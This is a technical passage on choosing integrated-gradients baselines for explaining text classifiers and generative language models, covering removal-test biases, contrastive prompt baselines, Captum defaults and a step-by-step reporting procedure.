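Enguehard found MASK much better than PAD on film reviews, while Aghababaei and colleagues found MASK slightly worse than PAD, zero and the mean embedding on a model of agency. Both studies measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and both included a version of RoBERTa. Their disagreement could come from how the tests remove words, the strange text this leaves behind, or differences in the models and settings.

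### When the test inserts the baseline's own token

A removal test either replaces words with something else or deletes them. The experimenter therefore has to decide how to represent missing information, which is also the decision involved in choosing a baseline. If the test represents missing information the same way a baseline does, it may favour that baseline.

The function F = 3x₁ − 2x₂ outputs 5 at the input (1, −1). If the baseline is 0 in both positions, the attributions are 3 and 2, so x₁ ranks first. If the baseline is 1 in both positions, they are 0 and 4, so x₂ ranks first. The table shows how far the output falls when a test removes the top-ranked variable.

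| Baseline | Top-ranked variable | Drop if the test inserts 0 | Drop if the test inserts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | x₂ | 2 | 4 |

Each baseline wins the test that inserts its own value, although both sets of attributions are correct for their baselines.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found this effect in text classifiers. They studied input marginalization, which scores a word by replacing it with BERT's suggestions and measuring how much the classifier's output changes on average. Its inventors had reported that it beat simpler methods that replace the word with PAD or UNK, but their test also used BERT to fill the gaps. Pham and colleagues repeated that test and ran another that deletes the words instead. They also added a method that scores a word by deleting it.

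Both tests remove up to 20 per cent of the tokens, one at a time, and average the classifier's remaining confidence, so a lower average is better. For each pair of sentences in the e-SNLI dataset, the classifier has to decide whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input marginalization | Replace with PAD | Replace with UNK | Delete |
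|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| SST2 | BERT fills the gaps | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI | BERT fills the gaps | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |

When the test deletes words, the deletion method comes first on both datasets and input marginalization comes last. When BERT fills the gaps instead, input marginalization comes first, and the deletion method comes last on SST2. Pham and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also favour methods that treat removed words the way the test does.

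None of these methods is IG, but sequential IG is closely related. Before rescaling, sequential IG's score for a word is the change in output when the baseline token replaces that word. A test that removes one word by inserting the same token measures exactly this change, so no other method can outperform sequential IG on it. The guarantee weakens when the test removes several words at once, because the words interact.

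### Did a shared token decide the published results?

The studies of IG on text removed words in different ways:

| Study | Measure | How the test removes words | Baseline that matches the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and Ren | Log-odds | Inserts zero padding | PAD |
| Sanyal and Ren | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency | Deletes them | None |
| Enguehard | Log-odds | Probably inserts the baseline token | PAD or MASK, whichever is in use |
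| Enguehard | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency | Almost certainly deletes them | None |
| Aghababaei and colleagues | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency | Deletes them | None |
| Bastings and colleagues | Rank of planted tokens | Removes nothing | None |

Enguehard writes that all his measures "mask" words, which would favour the MASK baseline if he meant it literally. But Sanyal and Ren say they delete words to measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and their scores for gradient times input with DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes (0.068 and 0.315) match those in both his PAD and his MASK experiments. The scores would be very unlikely to match if he had replaced words with MASK instead of deleting them.

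Only the log-odds test seems to have inserted the baseline's token. Its score in the PAD experiments, −0.152, again matches the score from Sanyal and Ren, who inserted padding for this measure.

The result for RoBERTa on SST2 is less clear. Gradient times input has a log-odds score of −0.318 with PAD and −0.199 with MASK, but its comprehensiveness also changes, from 0.085 to 0.076, as does its sufficiency, from 0.398 to 0.426. Something besides the inserted token must have changed, perhaps the fine-tuned copy of the model.

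MASK's large gains in comprehensiveness therefore don't come from a test that inserts MASK. Both studies deleted words, so a shared token can't explain why Enguehard's results differ from those of Aghababaei and colleagues. The bias from circularity mainly affects the log-odds scores here.

### Damaged text and lost information

Deleting words has a different weakness. The output may fall because the text is odd rather than because an important word is missing, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted removal tests. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) applies this objection to the usual tests for text, which delete words or insert fixed values, and argues for replacements that keep the input similar to the training data.

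Enguehard's log-odds scores give a rough idea of how much the choice of replacement token matters. For BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, gradient times input selects the same words in both experiments, so any difference in the scores must come from how the model reacts to the two tokens. The scores imply that the predicted class kept about 65 per cent of its probability, as a geometric mean, when MASK replaced those words, but only 45 per cent when PAD did. On the log scale, PAD had 1.6 to 2.4 times the effect of MASK for BERT and RoBERTa across the three datasets. DistilBERT showed no consistent pattern.

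This kind of damage raises the comprehensiveness of any ranking, even a random one. It changes which baseline scores best only if one baseline tends to select words whose removal leaves especially odd text. Comparing each explanation with random selections of the same size would show how much of a score comes from damage, but neither Enguehard nor Sanyal and Ren report this control.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared explanations with random selections of tokens on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. They then counted how many of 50 random selections the explanation beat. In 18 of 56 English tests with deletion, it beat fewer than half, which is worse than chance. The explanations came from attention weights and plain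 gradients, not from IG.

How the test removed words could also change which method looked better. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, when the test deleted words, attention beat 86 per cent of the random selections and gradients beat 84 per cent. When the test filled the gaps, gradients beat 83 per cent and attention only 43 per cent. This was the largest difference in the study. On short texts, the median difference for attention was only 1.7 percentage points.

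On whole IMDB reviews, filling the gaps usually gave higher results than deletion, for example 92 per cent against 71 for attention on Llama 3.2. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it badly, while filling the gaps at least preserves its length. Two studies could therefore disagree because their texts differ in length. But length doesn't explain Enguehard's result, because MASK beat PAD on both short sentences and whole reviews.

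### Remedies and their side effects

Filling gaps with plausible words makes the text less strange, but it can hide a word's importance. In an example from Pham and colleagues, a review calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. If "stepping" is missing, BERT restores it with a probability of 0.98. Input marginalization then compares the review mostly with itself, so the word scores near zero however much the classifier relies on it. The score stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights. Using words from other texts avoids this problem, but those words may themselves point to a label. Basu and Chakraborty exclude words that indicate a label, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

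Another remedy is to train the classifier on damaged text. The ROAR test (remove and retrain) deletes the top-ranked words from the training and test data, trains a new classifier and checks how much accuracy falls. Pham and colleagues trained five classifiers for each setting and found no advantage for input marginalization. The only significant difference favoured the deletion method. After 10 per cent of the tokens were deleted, accuracy was 74.6 per cent with the deletion method and 76.2 per cent with input marginalization, where lower is better. However, a new classifier may learn to use words that the original ignored, so ROAR doesn't directly test an explanation of the original. Basu and Chakraborty make a similar objection to F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes the model on altered inputs before testing it.

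*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to the selected tokens instead of deleting them, so the remaining words keep their positions. None of the usual baselines matches this method, because the model can still attend to PAD, MASK and zero vectors.

Some newer tests also resemble a particular baseline. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine "soft" tests, which set word embeddings to zero at random, with probabilities that depend on the attributions. These tests avoid a sharp cut-off between important and unimportant words, but they compare the change in output with the change caused by an all-zero input, so they could favour a zero baseline just as a test that inserts MASK could favour MASK. A test's name can also be misleading, as in *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which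 explains a dementia classifier and calls its measure "deletion" but masks the words.

Huang and Chan found a further bias in soft tests. A method whose scores average 0.6 keeps about 12 words of a 20-word text, while one whose scores average 0.3 keeps about 6, so the first may look better only because more text remains. They correct this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes the expected number of words kept the same for every method. A new baseline can shift the scores of all words together, so comparisons of baselines need the same correction unless scaling the scores to between 0 and 1 already removes the shift.

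### A new path and a new baseline at once

Sinha Roy and Kundu's uniform discretized IG changes both the path and the baseline. They report a comprehensiveness of 0.389 for DistilBERT on SST2, compared with 0.248 for ordinary IG, and conclude that evenly spaced points near real words give better attributions.

Sinha Roy and Kundu almost certainly started ordinary IG from PAD, because all six of their SST2 scores for it equal Sanyal and Ren's to three decimal places, and Sanyal and Ren used PAD. Sinha Roy and Kundu's log-odds score for discretized IG, −1.229, also appears in Sanyal and Ren's paper, for a version with extra points along the path. Sinha Roy and Kundu say they added points in the same way.

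Enguehard's results supply most of the missing comparisons for DistilBERT on SST2:

| Path | Comprehensiveness from PAD | Comprehensiveness from MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Straight (ordinary IG) | 0.248 (Sinha Roy and Kundu), 0.251 (Enguehard) | 0.445 (Enguehard) |
| Discretized | 0.301 (Sinha Roy and Kundu), 0.310 (Enguehard) | 0.384 (Enguehard) |
| Uniform discretized | Not reported | 0.389 (Sinha Roy and Kundu) |

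The reported gain is 0.141. Switching ordinary IG from PAD to MASK raises comprehensiveness by 0.194, and then switching to the new path lowers it by 0.056. On these figures, the change of baseline accounts for more than the whole gain.

That calculation combines scores from different papers, which is safe only if the models, texts and tests match. Gradient times input offers a check, because neither the baseline nor the path affects it. For DistilBERT on SST2, Sanyal and Ren report 0.112, as does Enguehard, so their set-ups seem to match. For BERT, Sanyal and Ren report 0.168 and Enguehard reports 0.092. This gap of 0.076 is larger than the 0.052 by which Enguehard's ordinary IG from MASK beats uniform discretized IG on BERT. The conclusion against the new path is therefore fairly secure for DistilBERT but not for BERT.

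Sinha Roy and Kundu also tested a BERT model that finds answers in a passage, and masked half of the tokens instead of a fifth. For predicting where the answer starts, comprehensiveness was 0.742 for their method, 0.732 for ordinary IG and 0.724 for discretized IG. Masking half of the tokens may ruin the prediction under almost any reasonable ranking of them, which would leave little room for the path or baseline to affect the score.

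### Settings that change the winner

Bastings and colleagues removed no words, so neither circularity nor damaged text affects their results. Even so, the best baseline for BERT depends on whether IG explains the logit or the probability. The table shows the average precision of IG with 100 steps over their nine tests with planted tokens.

| Output that IG explains | Zero | MASK | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
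| Logit | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Probability | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

On probabilities, the zero baseline wins six of the nine tests, MASK wins two and PAD wins one. Both rows use the same models, texts and planted tokens.

The probability's slope equals the logit's slope multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. IG on probabilities therefore gives most weight to the part of the path where the classifier is undecided. If that part is short, few of the 100 steps fall within it. Using 1,000 steps raises MASK's average only from 0.43 to 0.46, so having too few steps explains only a little of its decline. Enguehard describes his output only as a measure of sentiment and doesn't specify whether he explained logits or probabilities.

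Differences in architecture, data and step count can't explain much of the disagreement between Enguehard and Aghababaei and colleagues. Switching from PAD to MASK raised the comprehensiveness of Enguehard's RoBERTa models by 0.18 to 0.27, so the baseline can have a large effect on RoBERTa. Both studies used text from IMDB. Enguehard took 50 steps and Aghababaei and colleagues took 300, but comprehensiveness in the 300-step study had already levelled off by step count 50.

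The treatment of signs is a more likely explanation. In Bastings and colleagues' tests, IG from the zero baseline often seemed to give the decisive token a large attribution with the wrong sign. Suppose that three words should have attributions of 2, 0.5 and 0.1, but a baseline gives the first word −2. A ranking from highest to lowest puts that word last, while a ranking by absolute size still puts it first. Aghababaei and colleagues rank by absolute size, so their test can't detect this error. Sanyal and Ren, whose set-up Enguehard followed, select the words with the top attributions and mention no absolute values. Baselines whose attributions differ mainly in sign would then look similar in Aghababaei and colleagues' study and very different in Enguehard's.

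This could explain why the four baselines scored so similarly on the agency model, but not why MASK came last. MASK's last place remains unexplained and may be a peculiarity of this one fine-tuned model. A model output too far from zero at the MASK baseline could have shifted all the attributions and disturbed a ranking by absolute size, but PAD and the mean embedding had high outputs on long texts and still did as well as the zero baseline.

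The studies may also have applied IG at different points in the network. The zero baseline's attributions depend on whether IG is applied before or after the first normalisation, which could explain why zero did well for Aghababaei and colleagues and badly for Bastings and colleagues. But neither study reports trying both points on the same model, so only the mathematics supports this explanation.

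### What a fair test would look like

A fair comparison would use planted tokens, so that the right answer doesn't depend on any method of removing words. It would need several planting rules, since PAD beat MASK under the simplest rule on SST2 and lost under the other two. It would also need several kinds of model and several fine-tuned copies of each, because Bastings and colleagues' results come from one copy and one run.

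On ordinary text, the experimenter should vary the baseline and the replacement independently. Let d_M be the lead in comprehensiveness of the MASK baseline over the PAD baseline when the test inserts MASK, and d_P the same lead when it inserts PAD. Then

lead of the MASK baseline = (d_M + d_P) / 2

bonus for a matching token = (d_M − d_P) / 2

If the MASK baseline leads PAD by 0.10 when the test replaces tokens with MASK, and trails by 0.02 when it replaces them with PAD, its average lead is 0.04 and matching the baseline to the test adds 0.06. Running only the first test would overstate the lead by a factor of 2.5. The comparison should also include tests that delete tokens or block attention to them, because these don't match any of the baselines.

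Each score also needs to be compared with the scores of random selections of the same size. Fifty random selections are enough for a rough check, but under Basu and Chakraborty's formula they can't give a p-value below 1/51, or about 0.02. Comparing many baselines, models and replacements requires more random selections, because some results will have p-values that low by chance.

The remaining settings should be the same for every baseline. The experimenter should apply IG at the same point in the network and keep the start marker and separators in place, including for the zero baseline. The experimenter should also compute attributions for both logits and probabilities, and rank words by both signed value and absolute size, since either choice can change which baseline does best.

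Each result should be reported with its completeness error, both as a raw number and as a share of the output difference. The share can be large even when the raw error is small, if the output at the baseline is close to the output for the text. Sinha Roy and Kundu report median errors of 15 to 31 per cent for their own method and 30 to 110 per cent for discretized IG, so some published comparisons rank attributions whose sum is far from the output difference. The reported error also depends on the formula used to calculate it. For what appears to be the same run of discretized IG on DistilBERT, with the same log-odds score of −1.229, Sanyal and Ren report an error of 3.7 per cent and Sinha Roy and Kundu report 33 per cent.

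Running the removal tests on the texts with planted tokens would also show which removal test to trust. If blocking attention ranks the baselines in the same order as the planted tokens do, and inserting MASK does not, then blocking attention is the better test for reviews where nobody knows the right answer.

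## Which baseline suits a generative language model?

Most of the experiments so far explain classifiers, which take a finished text and return one answer. A generative model such as Llama or Qwen generates its answer token by token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each new token as a separate classification over the vocabulary, with the input growing by one token at each step. IG can explain any of these classifications, but the baseline must replace the prompt and perhaps part of the model's answer.

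### What the baseline has to replace

Apart from diffusion models such as Steerling, few generative models have been trained to associate a mask token with missing words. Padding is also less uniform than in BERT. *Jacobian Scopes* tests attribution methods on three families of open models and had to use a different kind of filler for each. Llama 3.2 reserves a token for padding during fine-tuning, and Gemma 3 has an ordinary padding token. Qwen 2.5 uses the same token for padding and the end of a text, so a PAD baseline on Qwen is a row of end-of-text markers.

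A chat model's prompt also contains a template around the user's words, with markers that show whose turn it is and often a block of standing instructions. A baseline that erases the whole prompt removes this template too, so the template can receive much of the attribution.

The first position needs particular care. Attention weights at each position must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant, and trained decoders tend to put the surplus on the first few tokens, whatever they are. Researchers call this an attention sink. A baseline that removes the first token disturbs this mechanism throughout the network, and IG attributes the disturbance to that token.

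We also have to choose whether the baseline keeps the words the model has already generated. Suppose a model answers a question with "Paris, France", and we want to explain "France". By then, "Paris" is part of the input. If the baseline blanks it, "Paris" will probably get most of the attribution. If the baseline keeps it, "Paris" gets exactly zero and all the attribution goes to the prompt. Keeping it suits someone who wants to know what in the prompt led to the answer.

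To explain a whole answer, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, hold the response fixed and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

F(x; y) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. The same F works for IG, although their method isn't IG. The attribution for a sum is the sum of the attributions for its terms, so one set of gradients covers a response of any length. However, a prompt word with an attribution of 2 for one response token and -2 for another gets a total of zero.

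### Zero vectors and the first tokens

*Jacobian Scopes* gives the most detailed account of how a zero baseline fails in a decoder. In one example, Llama 3.2 predicts that a person is "liberal", and measuring the length of the gradient at each token identifies "Columbia" as the main reason. IG with a zero baseline instead assigns most of the influence to the first tokens of the prompt and obscures "Columbia".

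To find the cause, *Jacobian Scopes* plots the gradients at individual points on the path. Near α = 0.01, where the input is almost blank, the gradients are large and concentrated on the earliest positions, and they shrink roughly exponentially further into the text. At intermediate points, function words such as "and" often score highest. The pattern resembles the plain gradient only near the real input, so skipping the first few points would not be enough to fix the explanation.

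The same paper tests IG on LAMBADA, a collection of story passages whose last word the model must predict. The test replaces the highest-ranked 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens and averages the change in the correct word's log-probability, with a more negative average being better.

| Model | IG, test inserts zeros | Gradient times input, test inserts zeros | IG, test inserts padding | Gradient times input, test inserts padding |
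|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.36 | −1.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −2.06 | −2.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.80 | −1.81 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

IG computes 20 gradients per explanation, but they don't improve its results here. It matches gradient times input on Qwen, as it did on BERT, and does worse on Llama. The test should have favoured IG when it inserted zeros, because IG's baseline is also zero. The large gap on the smaller Gemma model disappears when the test inserts padding, but that version hardly separates the methods, since even a random choice of tokens scores −0.63. However, IG came first in one of the paper's 12 main comparisons, on German-to-English translation with Gemma 3 4B.

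*Jacobian Scopes* concludes that IG performs poorly for large language models, though it allows that IG can work when the path stays close to normal inputs. Its experiments support a narrower conclusion, because they use only the zero baseline and score each token by the length of its attribution vector instead of the signed sum. If a token's attributions in two dimensions are +2 and −2, their sum is 0 but the length is 2.8. Normalisation near zero can produce large contributions of opposite sign like these, so the length may exaggerate the distortion. We can't tell how much the baseline or the scoring method contributed to the poor result.

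### Current practice

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) still uses an all-zero baseline for its Phi-3 models, with 50 integration steps. The paper studies which words lead a model to classify a prompt as a test rather than real use. It wraps each prompt in instructions that force the model to answer "Evaluation" or "Deployment", and explains the difference between the two logits. It sets the gradients for the wrapping instructions to zero so that the explanation covers only the prompt itself.

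Discarding the instructions' scores gives a different result from keeping the instructions in the baseline. The function x₁ × x₂ shows the difference, with x₁ = 2 for the instructions and x₂ = 3 for the prompt. From a baseline of (0, 0), each gets 3, and discarding the score for x₁ leaves 3 of the total of 6. From (2, 0), which keeps the instructions, the prompt gets all 6. With the (0, 0) baseline, the instructions fade in together with the prompt, so along much of the path the model has only a faint version of the question it is supposed to answer. The scores left after discarding also no longer add up to a difference between two outputs.

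*GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) offers more favourable evidence for IG. Its method finds the tokens that push a model towards or away from a preferred answer, and uses them to build vectors that steer the model's activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on three question sets was 50.08 per cent without steering. Steering raised it to 52.81 per cent with random tokens, 55.36 with tokens chosen by plain gradients, 58.17 by SmoothGrad and 59.75 by IG. Nguyen and colleagues call IG the most reliable of the gradient methods they tried, although SmoothGrad was slightly ahead on one of the three sets.

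We can't choose a baseline from this result, because Nguyen and colleagues describe theirs only as neutral and give the zero and mask embeddings as examples. Llama 3.1 has no trained mask token, so they seem more likely to have used zero. Besides using the baseline in IG, they replace the chosen tokens with it to compute the steering vectors. They also don't compare IG with gradient times input, so its lead over plain gradients could come from multiplying by the embeddings rather than from integrating along the path.

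| Study | Models | Baseline | What the baseline keeps | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jacobian Scopes* | Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 | Zero | Nothing | 20 |
| *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* | Phi-3 | Zero | Apparently nothing | 50 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | Zero or mask, not specified which | Not specified | 5 |
| Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments* | Models that read text and images | Padding or end-of-text tokens, and a black image | Template and special tokens | 8 |

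### Keeping the template

The last row of the table shows a baseline designed for chat models. Jiang and colleagues ask models to rate how concrete a word is, or how easily it calls up a mental image, while showing them an incidental picture. Their baseline, which they call structure-preserving, replaces only the user's text, using the padding token or, if the model has none, the end-of-text token. It leaves the template, special tokens and attention mask unchanged.

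This avoids two of the problems above. The template can't receive attribution for the answer, and if it comes first, the attention-sink tokens stay unchanged along the whole path. The attributions then show how the output depends on what the user supplied, given that there is a conversation.

Jiang and colleagues apply IG at the model's first transformer block, which complicates this slightly. If they integrate over the block's output, template tokens after the user's text can receive attribution even though their embeddings never change, because attention has already mixed information from that text into them. Integrating over the embeddings themselves guarantees that these tokens get zero attribution.

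The black image baseline needs similar care because a blank white picture differs from it in every pixel, and so can receive a lot of attribution despite being uninformative. This could affect the study's comparison of attribution to text and to image, since one of its several conditions uses a blank white picture.

End-of-text tokens are a questionable filler. *Jacobian Scopes* avoids start and end markers when it replaces words because they can act as attention sinks, but its filler for Qwen also marks the end of a text. In training, such a token usually separates unrelated documents. A row of them in the middle of a prompt may therefore weaken the influence of the instructions before it, in addition to removing the user's words.

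Liang and colleagues use end-of-text tokens in the same way. They replace only the tokens they want to explain, keep the rest of the prompt and the response, and divide the change in F among the replaced tokens. They run the model on both versions and use the slope between the two values at each operation instead of gradients along a path. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) between 0 and 2, this slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives 1, the same as IG. The explanation needs two runs and one backward pass.

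In a test that deletes top-ranked tokens, DeltaTrace had the best score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B. IG wasn't among the seven, so the result doesn't show how IG would do from the same baseline. It does suggest that a structure-preserving baseline can support useful explanations of long answers, and that the blended inputs between the baseline and the actual input may cause some of IG's problems.

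### A real prompt as the baseline

Replacing words with any filler gives the model an unusual text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) measured this by checking whether an altered sentence was less likely, according to a language model, than 99 per cent of the originals. Texts with erased, unknown or masked words were out of distribution for instruction-tuned models, while models fine-tuned for the task were less sensitive. Rewriting the text into a fluent alternative avoided the problem. The study used such rewrites in its tests, but its own version of IG used a zero baseline and five steps.

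A contrastive baseline applies it to IG. The baseline is a real prompt that differs from the input in one respect. Take these two prompts, and assume that each word and the comma are single tokens:

- Input: "The king lost his crown, so"
- Baseline: "The queen lost her crown, so"

Let F be log p("he") − log p("she") for the next token. A positive F means "he" is more probable than "she". Both prompts have seven tokens, so IG can subtract one from the other position by position. They differ only at the second and fourth positions. The following outputs are invented for illustration.

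| Prompt | F |
|---|---|
| The king lost his crown, so | 3 |
| The king lost her crown, so | −1 |
| The queen lost his crown, so | 0 |
| The queen lost her crown, so | −3 |

The total to divide is 3 − (−3) = 6. Let a be 0 for "queen" and 1 for "king", and let b be 0 for "her" and 1 for "his". The simplest function that fits the table is

F = −3 + 2a + 3b + ab

Along the path, a and b rise together from 0 to 1. The slope for a is 2 + b, which averages 2.5, and the slope for b is 3 + a, which averages 3.5. "King" therefore gets 2.5 and "his" gets 3.5.

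These numbers explain only why the model favours "he" over "she" more strongly after the first prompt than after the second, not why it predicts a pronoun at all. "Crown" gets exactly zero because it is in both prompts, whether or not the model uses it. Using a padding baseline would give "crown" its own score and answer a broader question.

The contrast also avoids two technical problems. The first token never changes, so the attention sink stays in place. The path connects two ordinary words and doesn't usually pass near the zero vector. Swapping the two prompts reverses the path, so with the same F every attribution changes sign, which provides an easy check on the code.

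With only two differences, IG isn't necessary, because the four outputs in the table give the Shapley values directly. Changing "queen" to "king" raises F by 2 when "her" is present and by 3 when "his" is present, an average of 2.5. The same calculation gives 3.5 for "his". IG gives the same values here because the invented function is simple, but the two methods can differ in a real model. The direct method uses only whole words, but ten differences would take 1,024 runs, so IG becomes more attractive.

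The main restriction is that both prompts must have the same number of tokens. If the tokenizer split "queen" into two tokens, every later word would move one position to the right, and the path would blend "lost" with half of "queen". Padding the shorter prompt brings back the filler that the contrast was meant to avoid, so it is usually better to look for another word.

### Prompt pairs in published work

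In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) apply IG to pairs of real prompts, but not between their input embeddings. Both prompts in a pair describe the same ethical dilemma, and one adds a suggestion that the narrator is in the wrong. The researchers hold the response fixed and train a small module to add edits to the activations after the model's middle layer that make the next-token probabilities under one prompt match those under the other.

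IG then runs from no edits to the full edits in 16 steps and divides the improvement in the match among the positions. The baseline is again a zero vector, but here zero means "no edit", so the model processes a real prompt as usual. The module learns to match outputs rather than activations, so the two prompts can differ in length.

To test the attributions, Im and colleagues took the five edits with the largest scores in each text and five random ones, then measured the effect of removing each one individually. The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for a Gemma 4 model and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model. Edit size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53. Choosing half of the edits for their high IG scores makes a high correlation easier to reach. The edits also removed only 47.8 per cent of the mismatch for DeepSeek, so the attributions can't account for the rest of the suggestion's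 influence.

High scores often fell on the question and on spaces, line breaks and punctuation. Gemma's accuracy fell from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent, although it openly acknowledged the suggestion in only a handful of 500 responses. A narrow contrast can reveal the suggestion's small effect, whereas a baseline that blanked the whole prompt would have mixed it with the effects of everything else in the story.

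A contrast can mislead if the model reacts to any change of wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends measuring how much the output changes under a harmless rewording and comparing that with the change the contrast produces. In the example, we could replace "lost" with "dropped". If F moves by 0.3, the change of 6 from switching the gender is clearly more than a reaction to new words. If F moves by 5, the attributions to "king" and "his" deserve little trust.

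### What a default of zero means

Many users never choose a baseline because their software supplies one. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* guide gives zero as the default, which means a vector of zeros if the user passes in embeddings, or token number 0 if the user passes in token IDs.

Token IDs can't be blended, so Captum's layer version of IG passes the input and baseline IDs through a chosen layer. According to Captum's source code, it then multiplies the gradients by the difference between the resulting activations. Captum's *Layer Attribution* page lists zero as the default baseline here too. With the embedding layer, this makes the baseline the embedding of token 0, repeated at every position.

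Which token that is depends on the model's vocabulary:

| Model | Token 0 | What the default baseline contains |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Padding token | Padding, including where the start marker and separator were |
| RoBERTa | Start marker | A row of start markers |
| GPT-2 | Exclamation mark | A row of exclamation marks |
| Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 | Exclamation mark | A row of exclamation marks |
| Gemma 3 | Padding token | Padding, including where the start marker was |

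A GitHub thread correctly describes Captum's default baseline of 0 as effectively PAD for BERT, but this doesn't hold for Llama. A Llama user who keeps the default compares the prompt with "!!!!!!", and any exclamation mark in the prompt gets an attribution of zero. Captum's class for preparing text prompts also defaults to 0, and its documentation can add to the confusion by saying that this number commonly represents the unknown token.

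Alibi, Seldon's explanation library, also defaults to zeros. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for text classification on the IMDB dataset* says that these are padding characters in its example, but that the right number depends on the tokenizer. Inseq is a library for generative models. One of its maintainers, answering a question from JanAthmer in 2024 or earlier, said that the default was the unknown token (UNK) and that users couldn't change it. Newer versions may differ. GPT-2's tokenizer uses the same entry for unknown and end-of-text tokens, so an UNK baseline on that model is a row of end-of-text tokens.

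### A working procedure

The following steps apply to both structure-preserving and contrastive baselines.

1. State the contrast in a sentence, such as "Why is 'he' more likely than 'she' after this prompt, compared with the same prompt about a queen?" This determines both F and the baseline. If two answers compete, use the difference between their log-probabilities. To explain a whole response, use the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

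2. Build the baseline. Keep the start marker, the template and any instructions that aren't part of the question, and replace the remaining words with real alternatives or a filler. Check that both inputs have the same number of tokens. Then convert the baseline's IDs back into text and read it, which immediately exposes a row of exclamation marks.

3. Run the model on the baseline and look at F and the most probable next tokens. If the queen prompt gave an F of 2.8 instead of −3, only 0.2 would be left to explain, and the honest finding would be that the model barely reacts to the change. For a contrastive baseline, run a harmless rewording as well.

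4. Compute the attributions and compare their sum with F(x) − F(x′). Captum can return this completeness error along with the scores. Double the number of steps until the error settles below about 5 per cent of the difference. The 5 and 8 steps in recent studies may be enough for some prompts, but only this check can show it. If the difference is close to zero, judge the raw error instead of the percentage.

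5. Repeat the analysis with a second baseline that asks the same question. For a padding baseline, this could be unrelated text of the same length in the user's part of the prompt. For the king and queen, it could be a prompt about a princess, if "princess" is also a single token. Padding would be a poor second baseline there, because it would bring "lost" and "crown" into the comparison and change the question.

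6. Report which of the top tokens survive. Suppose a prompt has 60 replaceable tokens and we take the top five from each baseline. Two random lists would share 5 × 5 / 60, or about 0.4 tokens on average, so an overlap of four is far more than chance. With only two changed tokens, the lists always overlap completely, and the signs and sizes of the scores are more informative. Bau Lab advises users to report and justify their baseline, and the report should also include F at each baseline, the completeness error and the tokens that appeared in only one list.

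Agreement between two baselines is stronger evidence when the baselines are different kinds of input. Padding and end-of-text tokens both replace the text with input the model rarely saw in training, and this could cause the same words to rank highest with both. If a token still ranks highly when the baseline changes from padding to ordinary text, its rank is less likely to be an effect of the filler.
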